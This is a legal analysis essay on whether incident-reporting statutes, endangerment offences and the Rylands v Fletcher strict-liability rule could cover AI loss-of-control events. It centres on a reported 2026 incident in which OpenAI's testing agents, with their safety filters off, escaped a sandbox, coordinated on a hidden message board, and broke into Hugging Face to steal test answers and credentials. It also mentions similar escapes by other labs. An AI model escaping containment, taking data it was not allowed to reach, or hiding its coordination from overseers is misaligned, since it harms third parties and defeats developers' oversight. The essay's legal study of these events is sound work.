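# Endangerment offences and strict liability for escaping hazards as models for AI loss-of-control law

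## When AI systems leave human control and nobody is hurt

Endangerment offences make it a crime to expose other people to danger, even if nobody is harmed. Strict liability for escaping hazards belongs to private law. Under the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, an English case of the 1860s about a reservoir that flooded a mine, a person who keeps a dangerous thing on their land is liable for the damage it does if it escapes, even if they were not careless. Both doctrines are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems now sometimes act outside the limits set by their developer or operator when those people cannot direct or stop them. Lawyers and engineers call this loss of control. The American state statutes on advanced AI tie most of their incident duties to death, injury or enormous financial loss, so a loss of control that hurts nobody can fall outside them, as one did in July 2026.

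### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that use an AI model to take long chains of actions without a person approving each one. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that it had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work, to see the most they could do. Some of the agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They took answers to the test from its production database.

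About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a court filing of November 2026. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), a television interview, Delangue spoke of 17,000 actions in four and a half days. The two counts may cover different parts of the same operation. The difference matters to drafters because a deadline in hours or days needs an agreed starting point.

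The incident caused modest damage and no physical injuries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the machines the agents had entered and replace the stolen credentials. It later confirmed that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report.

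Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. Five days later OpenAI said they were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had not released. On 28 July it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour of AI models, published one of 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out the preceding weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own document, that during those weeks the company missed or failed to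 act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Who noticed first is in dispute. OpenAI said in July that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has since claimed it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be true if the team saw something odd but did not recognise it as a break-in. If a developer's obligations start when it "discovers" an incident, the case could depend on the difference between noticing odd activity and recognising a break-in.

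Hugging Face has not gone to court. Its chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the complete records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. At the start of October, Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* still found no legal action by the company. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. Florida's attorney general then asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. OpenAI calls the LASST claim meritless, and it told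 CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court had ruled on California's allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The industry-wide part of that defence has some support. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in July that its models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Google reported unauthorised access during a security evaluation (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). California alleges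 that OpenAI's models had already reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and one Australian site that the agents hacked held health information.

OpenAI reported the largest number, telling California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of these incidents were public, according to SGGP. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

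### Why the law did not require a report

Three American states oblige the developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident": California through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, New York through the RAISE Act and Illinois through SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

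1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

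The first three have a harm trigger, so the duty begins only once somebody has died or been injured or, in the second, once losses have reached the billion. The definition includes "loss of control", but only when it kills or injures someone. Only the fourth has an event trigger, meaning that the duty begins when a defined event happens, whether or not anyone is harmed.

The reporting duty is light. A developer must report an event within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can pursue. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event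 qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack.

With no deaths or injuries, the Hugging Face incident could qualify only under the fourth category, which Arnold and Llerena examine element by element. On deception, the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive enough. But they may just have used every means available, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. In August, Fortune described the agents' message board as secret, which makes concealment easier to argue, although a channel the developer did not know about was not necessarily meant to deceive it.

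The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. The agents were being evaluated, but the evaluation measured cyber skills on a set task in a controlled environment and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena reason that an incident with limited monetary loss and no physical injury is far from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They add that greater cyber ability cannot be enough alone, because most improvements in a model raise the possible consequences of its actions. But OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and concluded from it that capabilities so far seen in tests do apply in real-world settings, so a regulator could fairly find that it demonstrated increased risk. Because every element must be met and each is open to argument, a cautious lawyer could advise a developer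 to report, while a less cautious one could make a respectable case for staying silent.

Arnold and Llerena conclude only that the incident was *arguably* not reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, went further at a state hearing on 10 August, saying the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. His view does not bind a court, but it shows how the state was applying its law that summer. SB 53 was the narrower successor to a bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both, now calls the narrowing a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

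One argument for harm triggers is that deaths and injuries are easy to verify. A company knows when someone has been killed or hurt, and an official does not have to decide what a model was doing. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting, think that "loss of control" and "deception" are difficult to prove, and would make them sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report. A developer with more than 80 such events on file would also have a lot of paperwork if it had to report each one.

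Arnold and Llerena object that the fourth category requires developers to know too much before reporting. Officials want incident reports so that they can find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk has grown, but the statutes require the developer to know this before it reports. A rule that requires reports only after mass casualties would give officials little information that newspapers would not have published.

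OpenAI's agents were escaping their test environments weeks before they reached Hugging Face. A duty to report escapes, not just injuries, could have alerted a regulator before there was a victim. But OpenAI missed several of those escapes and could not have reported them, so the duty would have made a difference only if someone had also been required to monitor for escapes.

### Crime, tort and fault

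A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes, and the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A tort is a wrong for which one private person can sue another, usually for compensation, and the claimant need only show that their version is more likely than not. One event can be both. For example, a driver who runs somebody over may face a prosecution and a claim for damages. Hugging Face took the first step towards a possible prosecution when it went to law enforcement. When asked on television whether he thought a crime had occurred, Delangue did not answer directly, but said that cyberattacks need to stay illegal and that the companies behind the agents should be accountable for them.

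States also bring civil cases, which fit neither description neatly. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. Nobody would go to prison, and Hugging Face would not necessarily receive anything.

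Crimes and torts usually require some degree of fault, and the *fault element* of a rule is the state of mind or carelessness it requires. The highest degree is intention, where the person meant to bring about the result. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Next is knowledge, where the person was aware of what they were doing or practically certain of the result. A person is reckless if they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not the person was aware of the risk.

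If OpenAI's staff overlooked the warning signs, that points towards negligence, whereas reading, understanding and setting them aside points towards recklessness. California alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs, which covers both possibilities, and elsewhere accuses it of knowingly developing models without adequate safeguards. The difference will matter a great deal to any prosecutor, and only OpenAI's internal records can show which it was.

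Negligence can be hard to establish. In UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a barrister analyses the incident as if both companies were English and suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw in its test environment was not reasonably evident to it. The escape may also have been unforeseeable, though the barrister acknowledges that each publicised escape makes the next one easier to foresee. If the earlier breakouts were as visible as Axios reports, that argument may no longer have held by July.

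A company can argue that it did nothing and its AI agent acted by itself. California bars this defence in civil cases. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST relies on this section, but it removes only that one defence, so a claimant must still prove everything the underlying claim requires. That is demanding for LASST, whose main claim, under the state's computer crime statute, is that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else's access to them. The section also refers to harm *to the plaintiff*, and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST responds that it spent its own staff time and resources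 on the incident.

Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. Lawmakers tend to use it for dangerous activities, or where the injured person has little chance of finding out what went wrong inside someone else's operation. Some forms are stricter than others. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but the claimant must prove the defect, only consumers benefit, and software does not count as a product. UK Human Rights Blog calls this *qualified* strict liability. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, but it too protects only consumers, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

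Strict liability removes only the need to prove fault, so a claimant under any of these rules must still show that they suffered damage. Strict liability alone therefore does not cover an escape that harms nobody.

### The choices a drafter faces

A legal duty for loss of control must specify which event triggers it, what fault it requires and what consequences follow. Existing rules, claims and proposals combine these elements in quite different ways.

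| Rule, claim or proposal | Event that starts it | Fault required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report under SB 53 | One of the four critical safety incidents | None, though time runs only from discovery | A report, and a civil penalty for failing to send it |
| LASST's computer-access claim | Access to a computer system without permission | Knowledge | An order to stop |
| Negligence in English law | Damage to the claimant | Carelessness | Compensation |
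| OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 | None: the duty applies throughout training and evaluation | None stated | Monitoring of models for serious incidents |

Engadget reports that the serious incidents in OpenAI's proposal include conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording doesn't require casualties, and it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

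The event is the hardest of the three to draft. It could be an agent's departure from its test environment, its entry into somebody else's system, or the developer's inability to stop it, and each definition covers a different set of cases. Minor cases show the difficulty. In two of the four outside accounts that OpenAI listed in July, its agents only read the contents and did not use the accounts in the attack. Arnold and Llerena would look instead to what the government and the public can learn from an event, and would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cyber, and security failures. This test is broader and more useful than one based on injuries, but it is also vaguer, and they accept that an agency would need power to refine the list by regulation.

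If a duty begins only when the developer *knows* that it has lost control, the rule rewards developers who monitor less, because they have fewer duties. The usual fixes are to begin the duty when the developer ought to have known, or to make monitoring a duty in itself. A rule without any fault element also avoids the problem. Few people would object to such a rule if the only consequence were a short report, but many more would if the consequence were prison.

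A law on loss of control must also set a consequence, which could be compensation, punishment, a duty to report or an order to stop. Compensation needs a victim who has lost something and is willing to sue, and Hugging Face, which had good reason to sue, sent demands instead. Punishment expresses blame, but a prosecutor has to find a person or company whose state of mind deserves it. Reporting is a small burden and informs the people who might act. Only an order to stop can end a loss of control still under way, but it also does the developer the most harm if the official who gives it is wrong.

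American politicians have not agreed on which to prefer. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, while Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public disclosure of incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge that the White House had obtained from AI companies, saying that a company could simply stop being morally bound. On 18 November, California published recommendations for new legislation that include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

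The three choices also constrain one another. Arnold and Llerena would let a light reporting duty cover a wide class of events and reserve the narrow definitions for more onerous disclosures. The older doctrines involve a similar trade-off. Under Rylands v Fletcher, the claimant need not prove fault but has to prove damage, and can expect little more than compensation for it. An endangerment offence requires no proof of harm, but the prosecutor usually has to prove recklessness or some other fault, and the defendant may go to prison.

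## Testing an AI escape against the rule in Rylands v Fletcher

### The flooded mine

Around 1860, John Rylands had a reservoir built to supply water for steam at his cotton mill in Lancashire. It was on nearby land, which he used with the landowner's permission, and he left the work to an engineer and a contractor. They found five vertical shafts filled with soil and rubbish in the reservoir bed and built over them. Nobody realised that the shafts ran down to disused horizontal workings, or that Thomas Fletcher, who mined coal close by, had broken into those workings. As the reservoir filled, the weight of the water burst the shafts open, and the water ran through the old workings into Fletcher's mine. According to UK Human Rights Blog, this happened twice, in 1860 and 1861, and Fletcher closed the colliery after a warning from the inspector of mines.

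Rylands himself had not been careless. His engineer and contractor had, but the law of the time did not generally hold a man liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. Fletcher sued in negligence, lost, and then argued that Rylands had to pay whether or not anybody had been careless. In 1866 the appeal judges unanimously agreed. Mr Justice Blackburn, who gave their opinion, said that anyone who gathers and stores on their land, for their own ends, "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" bears the whole risk of keeping it in, and must pay for all the damage that naturally follows if it gets out. His examples were cattle eating a neighbour's corn, filth from a privy running into a neighbour's cellar, and fumes from an alkali works making a neighbour's house unhealthy. In each case the neighbour has done nothing wrong, and would have come to no harm if the landowner had not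 brought the thing there.

Rylands then appealed to the House of Lords and lost. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), Lord Cairns approved Blackburn's statement but limited it. If water had collected on the land through its natural use and drained into the mine, Fletcher could not have complained. Rylands was liable because he had put the land to a "non-natural use", bringing in water that would not otherwise have been there. Lord Cairns illustrated the distinction with two earlier mining cases. In one, water trickled from an upper mine into a lower one, and the lower owner had no claim. In the other, the upper owner pumped up extra water to get at his coal, and he had to pay for the flooding below although he had pumped with care.

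Put together, the two speeches require a claimant to prove five things:

1. the defendant brought something onto land and kept it there for their own purposes;
2. the thing was likely to do mischief if it escaped;
3. keeping it there was a non-natural use of the land;
4. it escaped;
5. the escape caused the damage.

The rule does not require carelessness. Lord Cranworth said in his 1868 judgment that the defendant is responsible however careful he was and whatever precautions he took.

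### How later judges narrowed the rule

In 1868, the rule's requirements looked like a general law on dangerous things. Almost every later case made one of them harder to prove.

In Read v J Lyons & Co (1947), the House of Lords held that a thing escapes only when it passes from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside that occupation or control. A shell had exploded in a munitions factory and injured a government inspector working there. She did not allege negligence, and her claim failed because the explosion never left the factory.

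In Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather (1994), the House of Lords held that a defendant is liable only for a type of damage that was foreseeable. A tannery had spilled small quantities of a solvent over many years. The solvent seeped through the floor into the chalk and travelled underground to a borehole more than a mile away, which a water company had to abandon. The tannery was not liable because nobody there could have foreseen, at the time of the spills, that they would spoil a public water supply. The defendant does not have to foresee *how* the thing will escape. Rylands did not know about the old workings, but he would still have lost after 1994 because anyone can foresee that a large body of water will flood what lies below it if it escapes.

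The House of Lords narrowed the rule most thoroughly in *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A water pipe serving 66 council flats failed through no carelessness of the council's, and nobody noticed the leak for a long time. The water soaked into an embankment, which collapsed and left Transco's high-pressure gas main hanging unsupported. Transco shored up the main before it cracked and sued the council for the cost. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, thought that the test of danger should not be "at all easily satisfied". The defendant must have done something that he recognised, or by the standards of the time and place ought to have recognised, as creating an exceptionally high risk if there were an escape, however unlikely an escape seemed. He also replaced "non-natural" use with use that is extraordinary and unusual for its time and place. Transco lost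 because piping water to a block of flats met neither test.

He then tied the rule to land, treating it as a branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects one occupier of land against interference from another. The claimant must therefore have a right in the land that the escape affects, and nobody can use the rule to claim for death or personal injury. If an escaped AI system shut down a hospital's equipment and patients died, their families could not claim under the rule. The American statute SB 53, by contrast, covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody.

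In Gore v Stannard (2012), an electrical fault started a fire at a tyre business that kept about 3,000 tyres on its premises. The tyres fed the fire, which destroyed the unit next door. The trial judge held the business liable without negligence, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. The appeal judges reasoned that tyres are not exceptionally dangerous and that the tyres had not left the premises. The fire had, but the business had never brought or kept fire there. This is the most important of the cases for AI because a misbehaving agent does most of its damage to the outside world from the developer's own computers.

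An older case, Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute (1966), involved a hazard that spreads by itself. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that a virus had escaped from the institute's laboratory at Pirbright (as one did in 2007) and infected cattle nearby. The authorities closed the local cattle markets, and auctioneers who lost their commissions sued. Their negligence claim failed because their loss was only financial and they owned no cattle that the virus could infect. Their claim under Rylands v Fletcher failed because they had no interest in any land that the virus had reached, even though the virus was dangerous and could multiply after leaving the laboratory.

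Few claimants have met all these requirements. According to *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works*, a note on the Transco case, nobody could point to a successful claim since the Second World War, and one of the judges remarked that so much intellectual effort had "brought forth a mouse". Lord Bingham still wanted to keep the rule. He thought it was just in a few cases to make a careful person pay, and he worried that Parliament had passed statutes on reservoirs and water supply assuming the rule existed.

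### Australia and India

Two courts that inherited the rule from English law took it in opposite directions. In Burnie Port Authority v General Jones (1994), a contractor was welding near a stack of flammable packaging at a cold store in Tasmania when the packaging caught fire. The fire destroyed another company's frozen vegetables. A majority of the High Court of Australia held that ordinary negligence had absorbed the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. Lord Bingham later summarised their reasons: the rule was hard to interpret, judges had already weakened it, negligence had expanded greatly since the 1860s, and most people who could win under the rule could also win in negligence.

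The port authority still had to pay. The High Court held that a person who brings a dangerous substance onto their premises, or lets someone else do dangerous work there, owes a duty of care that they cannot pass on to a contractor. The care required rises with the danger, and for very dangerous things it can come close to a guarantee of safety. Australian law could matter here, given California's allegation about Australian government websites. An Australian claimant would have to prove carelessness, but a developer could not defend itself by saying that an outside firm had built its test environment.

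India's Supreme Court rejected the limits of Rylands v Fletcher in M C Mehta v Union of India, decided at the end of 1986. The case arose from a leak of oleum gas from a chemical plant in Delhi in December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster. The judges regarded Rylands as a product of a different kind of economy and declined to follow it. They held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous industry is absolutely liable to anyone harmed by an accident in its operations, with none of the usual defences, and that the larger and richer the enterprise, the more it should pay.

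Indian law therefore removes the requirements of land and unusual use, which claimants in AI cases struggle to meet in England. But the Supreme Court was describing industries that threaten the health and safety of the people who work in them or live nearby. Agents that steal answers to a test do not obviously threaten anyone's health. An agent that could interfere with a power grid or a waterworks would be a much better candidate, though even absolute liability requires that someone has suffered harm.

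### The Hugging Face facts, element by element

Suppose, as UK Human Rights Blog does, that Hugging Face and OpenAI were both English companies and Hugging Face sued under the current rule.

**Was anything kept on land?** Blackburn's word was "anything", and his examples included smells. A model is a large file of numbers on disks in a building, and a running agent is activity in processors there. A court could treat either as something kept on the land, although no English case seems to apply the rule to software. It shouldn't matter that a developer trains a model on its premises rather than bringing it in, because the alkali manufacturer also made his fumes on site.

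The rule is harder to apply when a developer runs its models on rented computers in a data centre that another company owns. Rylands did not own the land under his reservoir either, and Lord Cranworth was content to treat it as his for the purposes of the case. But Rylands controlled the reservoir, whereas a customer renting a share of the machines in somebody else's building may control nothing that a judge would call land. The building's owner occupies the land but did not collect the model for its own purposes, so a claim could fail against both companies.

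**Was it dangerous enough, and was the use unusual enough?** According to the UK Human Rights Blog, an escaped agent capable of conspiring with others is certainly "likely to do mischief". Lord Bingham's test is harder to meet, but the facts here favour the claimant. OpenAI had removed the safety filters from models it was testing for hacking and had confined them to an isolated system, which shows it recognised that the experiment would be dangerous outside that system. It could not defend itself by saying it had thought the isolation was secure, since the test applies however unlikely an escape seemed. Its better argument is about scale. Lord Bingham's examples of sufficient danger included munitions chemicals that exploded "with terrific violence" and some 500,000 tons of mining waste on a steep hillside, whereas the damage to Hugging Face was modest. However, the test concerns the risk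 of a serious outcome, not the outcome that happened.

Running software in a data centre is as ordinary as piping water to flats, but running about 1,200 agents on a hacking test with their safeguards off is not, at least for now. Lord Bingham's test depends on time and place, so a use can become ordinary as more people adopt it. OpenAI's public defence, that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, would therefore give it some support. That might not be enough, because the tanneries and chemical plants in the earlier cases were fairly common in industry, and Lord Bingham doubted that making explosives could be an ordinary use of land even in wartime.

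The requirement that the dangerous thing escape is a serious obstacle to the claim. The published accounts describe agents that reached out across the internet, but give no reason to think that the models' weights left OpenAI's machines. If the weights are the dangerous thing, then on those accounts they stayed where they were, like the tyres in Gore v Stannard, and only their effects reached Hugging Face. The agents did send Hugging Face a dataset that let them harvest login details, so something crossed the boundary. But that dataset was a tool for the break-in and not a hazard OpenAI had been keeping, just as the fire in Gore was a product of the tyres and the wiring and not the thing being stored.

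Hugging Face could reply that what escapes need not be what the defendant brought in. The alkali manufacturer in Blackburn's list kept chemicals, and what escaped was vapour. Electricity offers a closer comparison. In National Telephone Co v Baker (1893), a tramway company let current return through the earth, where it disturbed the signals on a telephone company's lines. The judge was prepared to apply Rylands v Fletcher to the current, although the tramway company won because it was acting under statutory powers. Hugging Face could argue that if current leaking through soil can escape, so can commands that travel down a cable and open a database. It could also argue that the dangerous thing was the running agent, since the weights do nothing on a disk, and that an agent is wherever its commands take effect.

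The electrical comparison is reasonable, but Gore v Stannard is a modern Court of Appeal decision, and a trial judge would have to follow it or find a convincing distinction. Most would probably follow it. The current was also the very thing that the tramway company generated and failed to contain, whereas an agent's commands are a product of the model, as fire is a product of what it burns.

Two other kinds of escape show how badly the rule fits. An agent might leave its test environment but get no further than the developer's other computers. The engineers would call that a serious loss of control, but in law there would be no escape, just as there was none when the shell exploded inside the factory. Or an agent might copy its own weights onto a rented server in another company's building. That would satisfy the escape requirement better than anything that happened in July, because the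 dangerous thing itself would be on somebody else's land. But if the copy then did nothing, the claimant would have no damage to sue for.

**Was there damage of the right kind?** The type of damage was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing its agents for unauthorised access to computer systems. Under Cambridge Water, it does not matter that nobody knew of the flaw they used to get out. But the damage must also be to the claimant's interest in land. Hugging Face lost the secrecy of some datasets and credentials, then spent money and staff time rebuilding machines and replacing passwords. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place. The machines are physical objects, but a company that keeps its data in somebody else's building has no interest in the land on which they stand.

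The best precedent for recovering clean-up costs is Transco's claim, although it failed in 2003. Transco sued for what it had spent to prevent its gas main from breaking. Lord Bingham rejected the claim because the defendant's water pipe was not dangerous or unusual, and did not object to that kind of loss. Money that an escape forces a neighbour to spend on averting a disaster might therefore be recoverable. But Transco was protecting a gas main, in which it had rights that the law treats as an interest in land, whereas Hugging Face was protecting accounts and files.

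Anyone further from the event than Hugging Face has a weaker claim. Hugging Face resembles a farmer whose cattle caught the virus. A business that could not work because it depended on Hugging Face's platform would resemble the auctioneers in Weller. So would Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose claimed loss is its own staff time.

**Would OpenAI have a defence?** The rule does not apply if the escape was caused by a stranger, meaning someone outside the defendant's control whose act the defendant could not reasonably have guarded against. OpenAI could hardly say that its agents were strangers, because an AI system is not a person in English law and its acts are therefore not those of a third party. The position changes if a thief steals the weights and releases them. The developer has its best defence in that case, even though it is also the clearest example of the dangerous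 thing leaving the premises.

Statutory authorisation is also a defence. If Parliament licensed the testing of dangerous models, a licensed developer might argue that the licence had displaced strict liability. Parliament could prevent this by stating in the same statute that strict liability still applies.

On the Hugging Face facts, the claimant would probably establish danger, an unusual use and a foreseeable type of loss, but would probably fail on escape and almost certainly fail on damage to land.

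### Whether an English court would extend the rule

Courts could change the rule, since judges made it. UK Human Rights Blog considers whether they might create a modified form of strict liability for escaped AI. The argument for doing so is that nobody outside the developer can see why a model did what it did, so a claimant may be unable to show what went wrong, let alone that carelessness caused it. But the blog describes an extension as unlikely, because most of the reported incidents could support a claim in negligence, and trespass to goods might cover what negligence misses. In Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia (2026), a court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. No court has yet decided whether an unintended intrusion into a database can be a trespass to goods.

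The prediction is probably right, though the blog's reason for it is not the strongest. Most incidents may well support a negligence claim, but Rylands v Fletcher exists for the cases where the defendant took care and the neighbour was harmed anyway. If a developer isolates its agents as well as anyone knows how and they escape through a flaw no one had discovered, there may be no negligence. The better reason is that the House of Lords has twice declined to create new strict liability. Lord Goff said in Cambridge Water, and Lord Bingham repeated in Transco, that strict liability for high-risk operations should normally be left to Parliament, because a statute can specify which activities are covered and let people know their legal position. The Law Commission had reached a similar view in 1970, when it doubted that anyone could define an "ultra-hazardous" activity precisely enough for a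 court to apply the definition.

Some lawyers think the judges gave up too soon on defining ultra-hazardous activities. Chan-Wei, in *A Thing Less Likely to Do Mischief*, an article in Oxford's undergraduate law journal, argues that a workable definition is possible. He proposes a separate test for these activities with a reduced requirement of fault, because a small lapse in them can do enormous harm. That describes the testing of hacking agents rather well. But his definition also requires the activity to be unusual in its locality, and the locality of an AI test is hard to identify when its effects can appear on any connected computer.

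The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its view of English law, the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), nine days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it. The statement does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

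The taskforce concludes that there is generally no liability without fault. If nobody was at fault and no contract covers the loss, the person who suffered the loss bears it (Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026). The exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which typically covers AI only when it is inside a physical product (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Neither Enyo Law nor SCL mentions Rylands v Fletcher in its summary, and if the Act is really the only exception, the rule has no role.

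The taskforce saw more scope for liability in negligence. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce's view is that a developer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely people supervise it. This resembles the foreseeability test in Cambridge Water without the requirement of land, and it suits the Hugging Face facts much better than escape liability does. It is not strict liability, however. Enyo Law discusses it as a matter of causation, so a claimant would presumably still have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it.

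Another passage concerns people who create a "source of danger" that others then misuse. The taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for releasing a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm it could do, but expected such cases to be rare. It compared the developer of a general-purpose model with a manufacturer of knives. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison, because misusing an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage than misusing a knife. The passage is about human misuse, so it does not fit the July incident, in which nobody misused OpenAI's agents.

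Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged that the statement had attracted questions about "liability gaps". He told the Law Gazette that one such gap arises where AI causes harm although the decision to use it was reasonable. Fletcher faced the same problem. Lavy did not offer a solution, and said that his team had deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be.

The taskforce did address the difficulty of proof. A&O Shearman reports that courts could draw inferences against a developer that failed to keep records, or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the EU's new product liability directive goes further for consumers by requiring a defendant facing a plausible claim to disclose relevant evidence, and letting a court presume the claimant's case if the defendant refuses. Such measures would answer much of the black-box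 argument for strict liability, but they would not help a claimant when the developer's records show it was careful.

### Orders to prevent an escape

Compensation, the only remedy discussed so far, comes too late to stop an escape. English courts can also grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any damage has occurred. Lawyers call this a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction, and it is the nearest equivalent in this part of the law to a remedy for danger alone.

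The claimant has to show that harm is coming. In Fletcher v Bealey (1885), a papermaker who depended on clean river water sued an alkali manufacturer for heaping chemical waste upstream that would eventually leak a poisonous liquid. The judge refused an injunction because the danger was not yet imminent and the manufacturer might find a way to prevent it, though the papermaker could return to court if the danger grew. More recent judges have been less rigid about timing. In Vastint Leeds v Persons Unknown (2018), the judge asked whether there was a strong probability that the defendant would infringe the claimant's rights unless stopped, and whether the harm would be so serious that money could not put it right afterwards.

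Before July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have met that test. Hugging Face did not know it was a likely target, and in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed several signs that its agents were getting out. A person cannot ask a judge to prevent a danger they have never heard of, so the injunction depends on somebody being told about earlier escapes. Tort law does not require a developer to tell anyone.

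Since July, Hugging Face would have a better case, because a first escape is good evidence that there may be another. It would still have to identify the legal right under threat. Rylands v Fletcher is a poor basis for the reasons already given, and also because the rule does not forbid keeping a dangerous thing. Rylands was free to have a reservoir as long as he paid for the flood damage. A threatened trespass to Hugging Face's computers would be a more promising ground, if the courts accept that an agent's unintended intrusion is a trespass.

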